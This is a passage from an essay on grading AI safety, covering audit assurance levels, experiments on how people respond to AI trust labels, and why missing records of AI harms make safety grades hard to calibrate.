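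| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, including hardware and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

These levels don't measure safety, since, as Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, the researchers considered the two highest levels infeasible. They roughly estimate that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 costs $1 million or more.

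The level matters most when the news is good. Suppose one developer in five has a serious hidden problem, which an AAL-1 audit would find 30% of the time and an AAL-2 audit 80% of the time (all invented figures). If neither kind of audit raises false alarms, the chance that a developer has the problem despite a clean audit is

AAL-1: (0.2 × 0.7)/(0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

AAL-2: (0.2 × 0.2)/(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%

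Both developers might get the same grade, but the one with the weaker audit is three times as likely to have the problem. If either audit had found the problem, that audit's level would hardly matter.

A separate grade for evidence would also help when a company discloses almost nothing. On a single scale, readers may not be able to tell whether a score means average or unknown, as with the 3 that RightShip gives uninspected ships. With two scales, a rater could distinguish "poor, on strong evidence" from "poor, on weak evidence", or withhold the safety grade. A rating based only on public documents would fall short of even AAL-1, which requires some access to internal information.

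Four coarse levels of assurance seem appropriate, because they correspond to different kinds of access and nobody could justify a score as precise as 2.28. But readers could easily mistake AAL-3 for a better safety grade than AAL-1. They might be less likely to misread a plain sentence such as "low risk, according to a three-week test of one model" than a second code beside the first.

Both the finding and its assurance level go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change, and results under the German standard for lower-risk AI apply only to the version the company assessed. A combined label therefore needs a date and a version number too.

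### How people respond to AI labels

Researchers have begun to test labels for AI products, mostly to see whether the labels affect trust. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) showed 102 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Participants rated their trust in each product and their anxiety about it, first without a label and then with labels that showed low, intermediate or high data protection, either as a graphic or as text.

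Trust rose and anxiety fell with each level of the label. The Bayes factor for the effect on trust was about 10^44, meaning the data were that many times more likely if the level had an effect than if it had none. This is overwhelming evidence that people noticed the difference, but it doesn't measure the effect's size. Text labels produced more trust and less anxiety than graphic ones, but people would pay a larger premium for a better level when the label was a graphic.

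People trusted unlabelled products about as much as those with an intermediate label. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) found the same with 100 people, more realistic advertisements and a traffic-light label for overall trustworthiness. Higher ratings on the label also made people more willing to use and pay for a product, but didn't change their opinion of the brand.

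Pfeuffer argues that labels with several levels are better than a pass mark because a missing mark could mean either that the product failed or that nobody assessed it. But a missing label with several levels is also ambiguous if labels are voluntary. A company that expects a "low" could gain trust by leaving the label off, since people would treat its product as intermediate. These results are therefore a stronger argument for compulsory labels than for any particular number of grades.

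Both experiments used imaginary products, so they can't show whether the labels led people to trust the right products. Each person also saw several levels, which makes the differences between levels more obvious than they would be to someone looking at one product. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally didn't affect trust in an AI system, although trust increased among people who trusted the organization behind the seal.

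The closest study to a combined format is *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), in which Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues interviewed 16 people and showed them labels for two image-recognition models. Each label had a large letter at the top and four measurements below.

| | MobileNetV3Small | EfficientNetB4 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | A | C |
| Accuracy | 63.2031% | 81.2765% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 59.2768% | 68.4251% |
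| Energy per image | 608.827 mWs | 1.64121 Ws |
| Running time | 1.28563 s | 2.35168 s |

The model with the A makes about twice as many errors as the model with the C, but it earned the better grade because it is faster and uses less energy. The letter could badly mislead someone choosing a model for medical images, while the numbers would make the difference in errors obvious. But a reader who misses the change of units in the numbers could think that the A model uses hundreds of times more energy than the C model, when it uses less than half as much. The four or five decimal places also make the figures harder to compare and are of no use to a buyer.

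The interviewees liked how quickly they could read the labels, and many of their remarks described how the labels could help with decisions. They also tried to use the details, with mixed success. One thought "robustness" meant that a model seldom made things up, which isn't a problem image classifiers have. Others asked how the measurements contributed to the letter grade, and several noticed the measurements' colour coding only when they saw the second label. They had hardly mentioned energy use when discussing what they needed from AI, but it became a main concern once they saw it on the label.

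Most of the interviewees had technical experience with AI, and five were former colleagues of at least one of the researchers. If they misread the measurements, ordinary buyers probably would too. Sixteen interviews can't show how common such mistakes are, and none of these studies compared a letter alone with the same letter plus a score. The energy label experiments remain better evidence on that question, where adding the running cost changed only a few choices in a hundred.

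Fischer and colleagues recommend labels that let readers adjust the weights and see more detail. This would suit a company's engineers, who could give accuracy most of the weight for medical images. But if a seller could choose the weights, it could pick ones that earned its model an A, so a public label should always show the letter grade calculated with the standard weights.

### The missing record of failures

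Credit agencies can check their grades against decades of recorded defaults, such as the 0.51% of A-rated corporate bonds that defaulted, but AI safety raters have no comparable record. Nobody can yet compare how often chatbots graded "Good" and chatbots graded "Fair" went on to cause serious harm.

Recording harms is a bigger obstacle to testing the grades than a shortage of use. Suppose "Good" chatbots cause one serious harm per million conversations and "Very Good" ones cause half as many. With about 23 million conversations in each grade, a researcher would expect 23 harms against 12, roughly enough for a statistically significant difference. Popular chatbots could reach that total quickly. But somebody would have to find the harms, decide whether the chatbot caused them, and count the conversations in which nothing went wrong. A missed bond payment is public and dated, whereas a person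 who follows bad medical advice may never tell anyone. Developers also replace their models so often that a record may describe systems no longer on sale.

A rater can't calibrate grades for existential safety by waiting to count how often companies lose control of a powerful AI system.

The lack of outcome data gives raters a reason to prefer broad grades. If nobody knows whether a chatbot that scores 3.2% causes less harm than one that scores 3.5%, ranking them by the decimal suggests knowledge of risk that the rater doesn't have. A few grades with wide gaps between them are more likely to put products in the right order.

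But the same lack of data also supports publishing raw measurements. A result such as "3.2% of these test prompts produced an unsafe answer" describes what happened in a test, and it stays true whatever researchers later learn about harm. A grade of "Good" sounds like a judgment about risk, but without outcome data the rater can't show that 6% is the right upper limit for it. If researchers eventually collect enough records of harm, they can use old scores, but not old grades, to find where the cut-offs should have been.

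The argument for raw measurements seems stronger for systems that a rater can test directly. A broad grade can still help people who don't know whether 3.2% is high or low, provided the rater describes it as a comparison with other systems and not as a known level of danger. Company ratings based on expert opinion are different, because the Index's 2.28 is an average of judgements and isn't based on a count of failures. The closest equivalent to raw data would be the individual reviewers' grades, published without names. They would show whether the seven experts agreed on a C or were split between B and D.
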